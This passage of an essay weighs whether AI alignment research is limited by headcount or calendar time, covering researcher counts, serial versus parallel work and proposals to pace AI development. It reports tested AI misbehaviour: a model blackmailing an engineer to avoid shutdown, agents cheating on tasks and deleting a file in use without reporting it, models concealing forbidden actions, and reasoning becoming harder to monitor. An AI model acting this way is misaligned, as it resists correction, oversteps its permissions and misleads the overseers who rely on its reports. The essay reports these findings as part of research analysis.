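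Managers can't replace everything a mentor does. Employers told MATS that the hardest skill to teach was "research taste", the ability to choose a promising question and recognise when to give up on it. A manager can keep a project on schedule, but may not notice that it is measuring the wrong thing. In the sparse autoencoder comparison, the two fellows thought that only autoencoders could find certain errors in their data. Their experienced mentor, Neel Nanda, suggested a simple check, which showed that an ordinary probe could find them too.

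Mentor hours are not the only limit. The April survey found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests they set a high bar or choose badly. Some large organisations told MATS they could have supervised more people but couldn't get permission to hire them.

AI is also changing which newcomers the field can use. Managers told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. The managers expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. The areas that are easiest for newcomers to join, those with separate tasks and quick, agreed scores, are also the easiest to hand over to AI agents. The field may mainly need people who can decide which experiments to run by the time a new fellow has learned to run them well.

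### Is the work open to many people the work that matters?

Some people think alignment is essentially a machine-learning problem that has had too few good machine-learning researchers. One essayist with this view compared an estimated 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. He argued that the amount of work done on alignment so far wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4, so the lack of a solution is almost no evidence of how hard the problem is. He wanted the best researchers in the world to work on it, with funding on the scale of the American COVID-19 vaccine programme.

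He thought adding people to the existing work wouldn't be enough, though, because most of it was either theory with little connection to real AI systems or methods that would predictably fail on AI more capable than people. He recommended choosing methods that might still work on such AI, then testing them on current models. His example was research on detecting whether a model is being honest without relying on people to label its answers. Many people could run such tests, but someone would first have to choose methods with a real chance of working on more capable AI.

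The participant who saw no new agendas was much more pessimistic about growth. He argued that nobody knew how to use 10,000 people in alignment, and that a field that large would end up chasing measures that had little to do with progress, as he thought cognitive psychology had done with statistical significance. Leading researchers had told him that so many newcomers were making it harder for them to think. Someone replied that 10,000 people could split into hundreds of small groups and try more agendas. He answered that large communities tend to push everyone towards the same ideas, even when divided into separate organisations.

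The history of sparse autoencoders gives each of them some support. Dozens of people converged on one method and spent much of their time improving the wrong scores. But researchers noticed the mistake within about 18 months, partly because several groups had checked the method in different ways. Researchers can correct such a mistake only where they can find out that they were wrong. In this case, ordinary probes showed them what a better result looked like, but only on today's models.

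## Has alignment progress kept pace with the growth of the field since 2020?

Judging a whole field is harder than judging one method because it requires comparing the total work done with how much closer researchers are to aligned AI. There are rough estimates of the work, but no agreed unit for measuring progress.

### How many researchers are there?

The usual source for the size of the field is a count by Stephen McAleese. In 2022 he estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment as well as areas such as security and testing. In 2025 he counted 604 technical workers at 67 organisations, plus about 500 people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy.

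He found the organisations partly with an AI search tool. For each one, he guessed how many people worked full-time on safety from its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications. Readers pointed out that he had overcounted in places, because some people at safety organisations do other work and one organisation appeared on the list twice. They also pointed out that he had missed academics who study the same problems without calling it AI safety, and probably many researchers in China.

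The biggest gap in McAleese's count is probably at the large AI companies. One version of his list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He mostly counted teams whose published work was clearly about safety, and he acknowledged that many other employees might spend part of their time on it.

A 2026 estimate for the companies is much higher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 people working on AI safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. The summary puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200, compared with McAleese's 15. OpenAI can hardly have hired that many in six months, so Olson and McAleese must have defined safety staff differently. Olson's method isn't public, and the figure may include people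 who moderate content or write policy. If McAleese had used Olson's figure for the companies, his 2025 total would have been nearly 900.

### How fast has the field grown?

McAleese fitted a curve to the years 2010 to 2025 and got a growth rate of 21% a year. That rate is too low for the period since 2020, partly because the curve also covers the slow decade before.

The other reason is that McAleese gave each organisation its 2025 staff for every year since its founding. His count therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it began. Someone who knew the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people that year. McAleese's method gives about 50, which he agreed was too high. In his 2022 study, he had assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. The two assumptions give very different results when each is applied to his 2025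 list.

| Assumption | Researchers in 2020 | Growth from 2020 to 2025 | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | – | 2.6 times | 21% |
| Organisations always had their 2025 staff | about 150 | 4 times | 32% |
| Organisations started with one person and grew steadily | about 80 | 7.5 times | 50% |

Neither assumption allows for organisations that shrink. OpenAI's number never falls on McAleese's list, although Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024.

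His figures for past years have also risen with each revision, because he keeps finding organisations he had missed. One reader concluded that, for the same reason, the true 2025 figure might be 50% to 100% higher than his count, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people. This wouldn't change the growth rate much if he missed a similar share in every year. The field seems to have grown by a factor of four to eight in five years.

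### Between 3,600 and 27,000 researcher-years

A 2026 online essay, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, estimates the total work on alignment since Eliezer Yudkowsky's first long paper about it in 2001. Its author asked several AI models to start from McAleese's data and add everyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety, counting each as a fraction of a person. One model estimated 3,500 to 7,900 researcher-years, and another attempt produced 12,000 to 26,000. The estimates differed mostly in how much they scaled up McAleese's numbers, and the author couldn't find a clear reason for the difference. He took the lowest and highest figures, added a little for research on how neural networks learn, and got a range of 3,600 to 27,000 researcher-years.

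The range therefore measures how much the AI models disagreed. As a rough check, McAleese's own list adds up to about 3,500 researcher-years if every organisation is counted at its 2025 size in every year. The bottom of the range is right only if he missed almost nobody, and the top is right only if he missed more than six-sevenths of the work. A total between 5,000 and 10,000 seems more likely.

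About 70% of all researcher-years on McAleese's list fall between 2021 and 2025, and the true share is probably higher because the list overstates the early years. If progress is proportional to effort, the field should have learned more than twice as much in those five years as in the previous 20.

### Why counting papers doesn't help

By one count, researchers published fewer than 20 alignment preprints and forum posts in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. The number of people on McAleese's list less than quadrupled in that time, so each person would have had to become more than five times as productive to account for the increase. More likely, people began to publish work they would once have kept to themselves, or to call more of their work alignment. The number of forum posts, which are easy to write, grew much faster than the number of preprints.

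Classifying papers is also difficult. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind, and used an AI model to identify those about safety from their titles alone. OpenAI's share seemed to be rising, but the margins of error overlapped or nearly did. Even a perfect count would show only how much the companies publish about safety, because each of the dozens of papers that improved the wrong scores for sparse autoencoders would count as much as either of the two that exposed the problem.

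### From 96% to zero

A better measure is how often AI systems misbehave in the same test. In 2025 Anthropic put models in fictional situations where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 about five months after Opus 4.

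Haiku 4.5, the first model to score zero, did so partly because Anthropic had trained it on situations much like the test. Sonnet 4.5, the only other released model trained this way, also had a blackmail rate near zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which came later and had no such training. The zeros from later models are therefore better evidence of progress.

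*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical version of the same work, compared several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4. It measured how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
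| Similar examples that also explain the model's values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the last row, the person has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training data looks quite unlike the test. This data still worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model did best on a separate, broader audit. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's principles also helped, lowering the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

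Kutasov and colleagues found that alignment training can carry over to new situations, at least when it teaches reasons as well as behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before the final stages of training. The documents affected answers to questions close to the training material. In ordinary chats, both kinds of document improved behaviour about equally, and when the model worked as an agent, neither made any difference. In a separate study, OpenAI got better results by rewarding a model for good traits in realistic conversations. The improvement spread to seemingly unrelated behaviour, and the model was harder to corrupt afterwards.

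In December, seven months after Anthropic's encouraging results, Lindsey (2026) gave a more pessimistic summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two Anthropic accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that good generalisation is possible and Lindsey was describing what usually happens. But his summary indicates that the May results had not solved the problem.

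### Is there a series covering several years?

The security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable figures for many models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

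These figures compare 20 models at roughly one moment, so they can't show a trend. They are also weak evidence of the effect of having more researchers. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, so two models from the same company differ by a factor of almost eight, and Google DeepMind's safety team can't have grown that much between them.

If Gray Swan runs the same scenarios for several years, it will produce the multi-year series that the field lacks. Extending such a series back to earlier years is harder because audits of cheating differ so much. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt cybersecurity tasks, examined each run individually, and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs. Earlier audits of a similar kind had found it in 0.3% of all runs and 3.4% of successful ones. Most of the roughly hundredfold difference between the lowest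 and highest figures probably comes from how hard people looked, rather than from AI becoming less honest.

Results from the blackmail test remain the closest thing to a trend, and they cover little more than a year. The test can't be extended back to 2020 because language models then couldn't work as agents. It can't show much future progress either, since a score of zero can't improve.

### Why is proportionality so hard to test?

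Even with good measures of effort and progress, researchers would face several obstacles in estimating λ, the exponent for how well people's efforts add up. The most basic is that the alignment problem keeps changing. Anthropic had mostly used ordinary chats to train Claude 4 to behave well. That had been enough for earlier models, but not for one that could use tools and act on its own. The researchers who fixed the blackmail problem were solving something that hardly existed in 2022.

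New models can also undo earlier progress. People have caught a lot of misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that models write before they act. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If a thousand people keep a safety method from getting worse, its success rate will stay flat and their work will look worthless.

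Some progress came from the people who built language models, who aren't alignment researchers and aren't on McAleese's list. Before 2020, many alignment researchers worried that nobody could write down human values precisely enough for an AI to follow. Language models then learned a great deal about those values from ordinary text. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* counts this among the main reasons for its author's growing optimism, and calls several such developments lucky breaks.

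Researchers' tools have also improved. A person with more computing power can run more experiments, and AI agents now run some experiments without help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, describe the study in which Claude's methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. They could test a method in about half an hour on one graphics chip. A count of researchers doesn't capture these changes, so if progress doubled between 2024 and 2026, it would be hard to tell how much came from hiring. Chen and colleagues say even the total effect of automation on alignment progress is hard to measure.

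The early problems may also have been easier. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. If he is right, the field has solved a large share of the problems it has faced so far, but that is little evidence that it can solve later ones. Progress per researcher could fall sharply even if λ were 1.

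### The distance to the goal

Nobody knows how much work remains, either. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to estimate this by comparing alignment with other fields after a similar amount of work. It uses 10,000 researcher-years as a middle estimate of the work done on alignment so far. By its AI-assisted estimates, work on steam engine safety reached that point in the 1880s, when it was nearly finished, and rocketry reached it around 1950, almost 20 years and more than three million researcher-years before the first Moon landing. The author thinks alignment is somewhere between the two and guesses that it is 10% to 20% done.

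A third comparison shows the weakness of this method. The essay estimates that mathematicians have spent 3,000 to 6,000 researcher-years on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The question is still open after 55 years. If alignment also depends on an idea that nobody has had, the amount of work done so far is almost no help in predicting how much is left.

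### One record, two explanations

It is generous to assume that people could agree on how close the field is to a solution. The middle of the essay's guess is that it was 15% of the way there at the end of 2025. If it was 5% of the way there at the end of 2020, which is an invented figure, then total progress tripled in five years. Total effort also roughly tripled, from about 1,100 researcher-years to 3,500, based on McAleese's list.

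Someone who thinks the work is parallel would say that each percentage point takes about 230 researcher-years, which leaves about 20,000 researcher-years to go. Someone who thinks it is serial would say that the field could hardly start until there were capable language models to study, and that it has since completed one step a year, each worth two points and dependent on the one before. Both explanations fit both dates equally well, but they give very different forecasts.

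| Staff from 2026 | Years left if the work is parallel | Years left if the work is serial |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 33 | 42 |
| 1,200 | 17 | 42 |
| 600, growing by 21% a year | 10 | 42 |

Yearly figures could in principle distinguish the parallel account from the serial one. The parallel account implies that the field advanced by about 1.1 points in 2021, when it was small, and 2.7 points in 2025, while the serial account implies two points in each year. Telling them apart would require measuring progress to within about half a point a year, but the best available guess for the whole 25 years is between 10 and 20 points. Any mixture of the two accounts would also fit the record.

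Better data on the number of researchers wouldn't show whether progress has kept pace, because nobody can measure progress. Correcting McAleese's count would only change the estimate of how many researchers each percentage point of progress takes. The growth since 2020 also doesn't show the effect of hiring alone, because money and people arrived together with better models, more computing power and more public interest in AI.

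### Who thinks progress has been fast?

Without a measurement of alignment progress, people rely on judgement. Boaz Barak of OpenAI is among the more hopeful. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quotes him as seeing "some good news in alignment", because models didn't show very significant scheming or collusion, so people could use some models to monitor others. He was more worried about whether society was ready for AI.

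The essayist who wrote about alignment's difficulty has also become more hopeful. His estimate of the chance of catastrophe is at most half what it used to be, mainly because of how language models turned out and what researchers have learned about aligning them. But he still thinks progress is too slow. He expects AI far more capable than people within five to 20 years, and thinks the field will very likely not be ready.

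Others point to what has gone wrong. By December 2026, Lindsey was changing his team's priorities, partly because AI systems had attacked real people and computer systems, and models had tried to cover up forbidden actions. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic says its audits can't yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

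Most of these people agree about how today's models behave but disagree about whether work on them counts as progress towards aligning much more capable ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, makes a similar point about Anthropic, which looks great to people who think its methods can solve the remaining problems and grim to those who think the problems go well beyond those methods. On the first view, a blackmail rate of zero is a step towards aligning more capable models, while on the second, the field may be hardly any closer to that goal than it was in 2020, despite having grown several times over.

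## What can be done if calendar time is the limit?

Without a way to measure progress, alignment researchers can't be sure whether the field needs more people or more time. They can still prepare for a shortage of time by starting the slowest work sooner, speeding up each step and looking for ways to divide work that seems indivisible. Companies and governments can also give them more time by slowing AI development, though this would require far greater sacrifices.

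### Starting the longest task first

Suppose a project needs a theory that takes ten years to develop, tools that take four, and test systems that take three. None of these depends on the others, but a one-year trial at the end needs all of them.

| Schedule | Theory ready | Tools ready | Test systems ready | Trial finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything starts at once | Year 10 | Year 4 | Year 3 | Year 11 |
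| Tools start two years late | Year 10 | Year 6 | Year 3 | Year 11 |
| Theory starts two years late | Year 12 | Year 4 | Year 3 | Year 13 |

Work on the tools could start six years late without delaying the project, but each year of delay on the theory delays the whole project by a year. The order matters even more when people are scarce. If two people share the project and one starts on the theory at once, they finish in year 11. If both begin with the short tasks, nobody is free for the theory until year 3, and they finish in year 14 after doing the same work. But a newcomer who needs a publication to get a job has good reason to choose a short task.

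Starting long tasks early takes few people, because only a few can work on each task at once. In Soares's toy model, the long pieces occupy only four of the 40 people. A field of 1,000 could put 50 people on 50 candidates for the longest chain and still have 95% of its staff for everything else. The small implosion group at Los Alamos is a good precedent, since it began work before anyone knew its method would be needed.

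Some long tasks are also easy to recognise. For example, if a newcomer takes five years to become a mentor, a field that will need more mentors in five years has to start training them now.

The deadline may be too close for this to work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean roughly an AI that a company would rather have than its entire human research staff. If they are right, people won't have time to finish a ten-year theory themselves. Starting one now would help only if the forecast is wrong, AI development slows, or AI can safely take over a half-finished theory.

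### Making each step shorter

The longest chain of dependent steps is hard to find, but a tool that everyone uses will speed up that chain even if nobody has identified it. Suppose a researcher needs 200 experiments in a row, each designed from the result of the last. They would take almost four years at one a week, but about ten months at one every working day. Making centres faster likewise sped up the Human Genome Project far more than adding centres did. But faster feedback helps only if it is informative. The usual scores for sparse autoencoders, for example, were poor guides to how useful the autoencoders were.

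Support staff can also shorten the steps. In an online discussion about how to make serial theory work more parallel, one participant suggested taking every other task off a researcher's hands, including cooking and mowing the lawn. If a theorist now spends 70% of the working week on theory and could spend 90%, a ten-year chain of steps would take just under eight years. An assistant's salary is a small amount to pay to save two years, but nobody knows whether the extra hours would be as productive as the rest, since a tired theorist may get little done in them.

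The same participant suggested having experts on call, so that a theorist who needs unfamiliar mathematics can ask someone instead of spending months finding and learning it. Grossmann did this for Einstein in 1912. It works when somebody already has the answer, which may be rare for the central questions in alignment.

AI can now do some of this work. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a commenter who used to think slowing AI down was pointless. But the commenter was "shocked" by how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers they knew, and now thought another six months might decide the outcome.

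But the same agents speed up the research that makes AI more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of research and dangerous AI is eight years away. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, alignment will take five years and dangerous AI will arrive in four. AI tools can help alignment finish first only if they speed up alignment research more than capabilities research.

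### Dividing theoretical work

Another participant in the online discussion proposed the hundred or thousand small teams of people with different skills. Each team would be a separate attempt at the whole problem, but its mix of skills could also shorten its work, since a programmer can test an idea while a mathematician refines it. The participant thought research groups undervalue good managers, who can prevent burnout and keep several people on one task when each would rather work on something different.

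Researchers who work well together are hard to find. Based on experience in academia, this participant estimated that only between one in 200 and one in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers interested in the same topic would share a way of seeing a new problem, get on well and make each other more productive. This is one person's impression, but it would explain why Soares's attempts to combine research leaders failed. Ten leaders make 45 possible pairs. If each pair has a one in 200 chance of working, the chance that at least one does is 20%. At one in 1,000, it is 4%.

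A bigger field would be more likely to contain two researchers who work well together. A hundred researchers make 4,950 pairs, of which about five to 25 should work well. Brooks counted pairs as overhead, but each pair is also a possible partnership, so growth can help even with work that only two people can share. Good partners still have to find each other. Talking with each of 200 people for an hour takes five weeks of full-time work, which is well worth it if an hour is enough to judge the fit. If judging it takes a week of working together, the search lasts almost four years.

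Theorists can also start on later steps before the earlier ones are finished. While one person spends three years trying to settle whether a conjecture is true, a second can work out what follows if it is, and a third what follows if it isn't. Whatever the answer, the next step is already under way. General Groves took a similar risk with his factories. With one open question, half of the later work is wasted, and the waste grows quickly as questions are added. Covering every combination of answers to five yes-or-no questions takes 32 people, and ten questions take 1,024. The approach also requires clearly stated questions, which alignment theory often lacks.

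Publishing half-finished ideas takes much less effort. Carnot and Post might each have saved others years by doing so. Suppose 100 researchers each take a week to write up an idea they have abandoned, and one of the write-ups saves somebody a year. The field has used about two researcher-years to save one, which is a net loss if researchers are scarce. But if that year was on the longest chain, the field gets its answer almost a year sooner. Some abandoned ideas might also help people build more capable AI, so researchers may have good reasons not to publish them.

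### Slowing AI development

All of these measures try to fit the research into the time available, but the alternative is to make more time. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the methods and agreements that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They wrote that society may need the option to gain time, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. By Mowshowitz's count, 1,224 people had signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

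Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. He likened studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

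This argument assumes that the important work requires studying capable systems. If Soares is right that the longest chain of work is conceptual, people could have worked on it just as well in 2023, and a year gained then would have been worth as much as a year gained now.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), proposes principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Amodei suggests that a company should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before using a much more capable new model to help build even better ones, in a passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

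Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the company's safety and security staff may use the new model during those days. This is an advantage over delaying everything, because it gives alignment researchers time with a stronger system before it starts speeding up capabilities research. Work that can only begin once such systems exist needs that time.

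Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. These transfers slow capabilities research, speed up safety research, and give safety teams the experienced engineers they have struggled to hire.

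### What does 90 days buy?

The value of a delay depends on how long a research step takes. A 90-day delay allows one complete step if a step takes three months, but only about a twentieth of a step if it takes five years.

A law would impose a wait after every major new AI model, so the delays would accumulate, though the total wouldn't simply be the sum of the waits. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2027 forecast. In that forecasting model, 60-day waits delay superintelligence by 126 days and 14-day waits delay it by 37. The effect is small because companies continue their research with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay increased linearly with the length of the waits, 90-day waits would delay superintelligence by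 about six months.

| Extra time | Three-month steps | Five-year steps |
|---|---|---|
| 37 days (14-day waits, as modelled) | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic's training delay) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 90 days (a single wait) | 1 | 0.05 |
| 126 days (60-day waits, as modelled) | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| 1 to 2 years (Amodei's hope) | 4 to 8 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 10 years | 40 | 2 |

The forecasting model could easily be wrong about how fast AI will improve. Still, the fixed waits currently proposed are all far shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for, and even two years would not be enough to complete one of the steps Soares has in mind. His rule that new models need matching gains in safety might work better. A company that had to show such gains before training a stronger model would have to wait as long as the research took, whether that was three months or five years. But someone would have to judge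 the gains, and there is no agreed way to measure them.

### Objections to slowing down

Competition is the most obvious obstacle to slowing down. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports that President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. Parekh, summarising Amodei, says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If the United States slowed down alone and gave up that whole lead, it would gain enough time for two to four steps of three months each, or for at most a fifth of a step that takes five years.

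Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and argues that only an international agreement can allow enough time. He recommends pausing as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate with China. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

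Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he expects enormous benefits from it, possibly including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, each year of delay will lead to many preventable deaths. Whether a delay is still justified depends on how much each year reduces the chance of catastrophe, which depends on how much of the longest chain of sequential research steps can be completed in a year.

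Companies also find it hard to slow down together. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

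In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's position. This is a reason to have somebody else set the limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is a bad idea.

Finally, people might waste the extra time. Soares welcomed the July letter's admission that society may need to buy time, but he doubted that two of the uses it named, security measures and stronger oversight, would achieve much once AI was improving itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei simply asserts that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks small. If alignment needs a new theory, an extra year of testing current models more thoroughly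 may not bring that theory any closer.

### How the best mix depends on one's beliefs

Suppose alignment will take 20 years with the present staff. Doubling the staff saves about eight years if the work is mostly parallel, taking the exponent λ to be 0.75, and nothing if it is mostly serial. In both cases, tools and support that shorten every step by a quarter save five years, and slowing AI by two years gives the field two more years. Starting the longest task two years sooner saves two years if the work is mostly serial and nothing if it is mostly parallel.

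The table shows the average gain in years for people with different degrees of confidence that the limit is serial.

| Measure | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the staff | 7.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Shorten every step by a quarter | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slow AI by two years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Start the longest task two years sooner | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |

With these invented numbers, hiring gains more than shortening the steps for anyone less than about 38% confident that the work is serial, and more than the slowdown for anyone less than 75% confident. The table can't rank the options, because some are much harder to carry out than others. Starting the longest task early costs a few salaries, so it is worth doing even for someone who is only 10% confident that the work is serial. Slowing AI by two years would probably require a treaty. But a slowdown could last much longer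 than two years, while a step that consists mostly of thinking can only be shortened so far.

Shortening the steps in research and pushing back the deadline both help whichever view is right, provided the tools that shorten the steps don't speed up capabilities research just as much. Some kinds of hiring also help under either view. An engineer who cuts the wait for an experiment from a week to a day is useful both to a crowded field and to a theorist working alone, and so is a manager who takes over a mentor's paperwork. Adding another researcher to an already popular method helps only if the work can be done in parallel, and perhaps not much even then.
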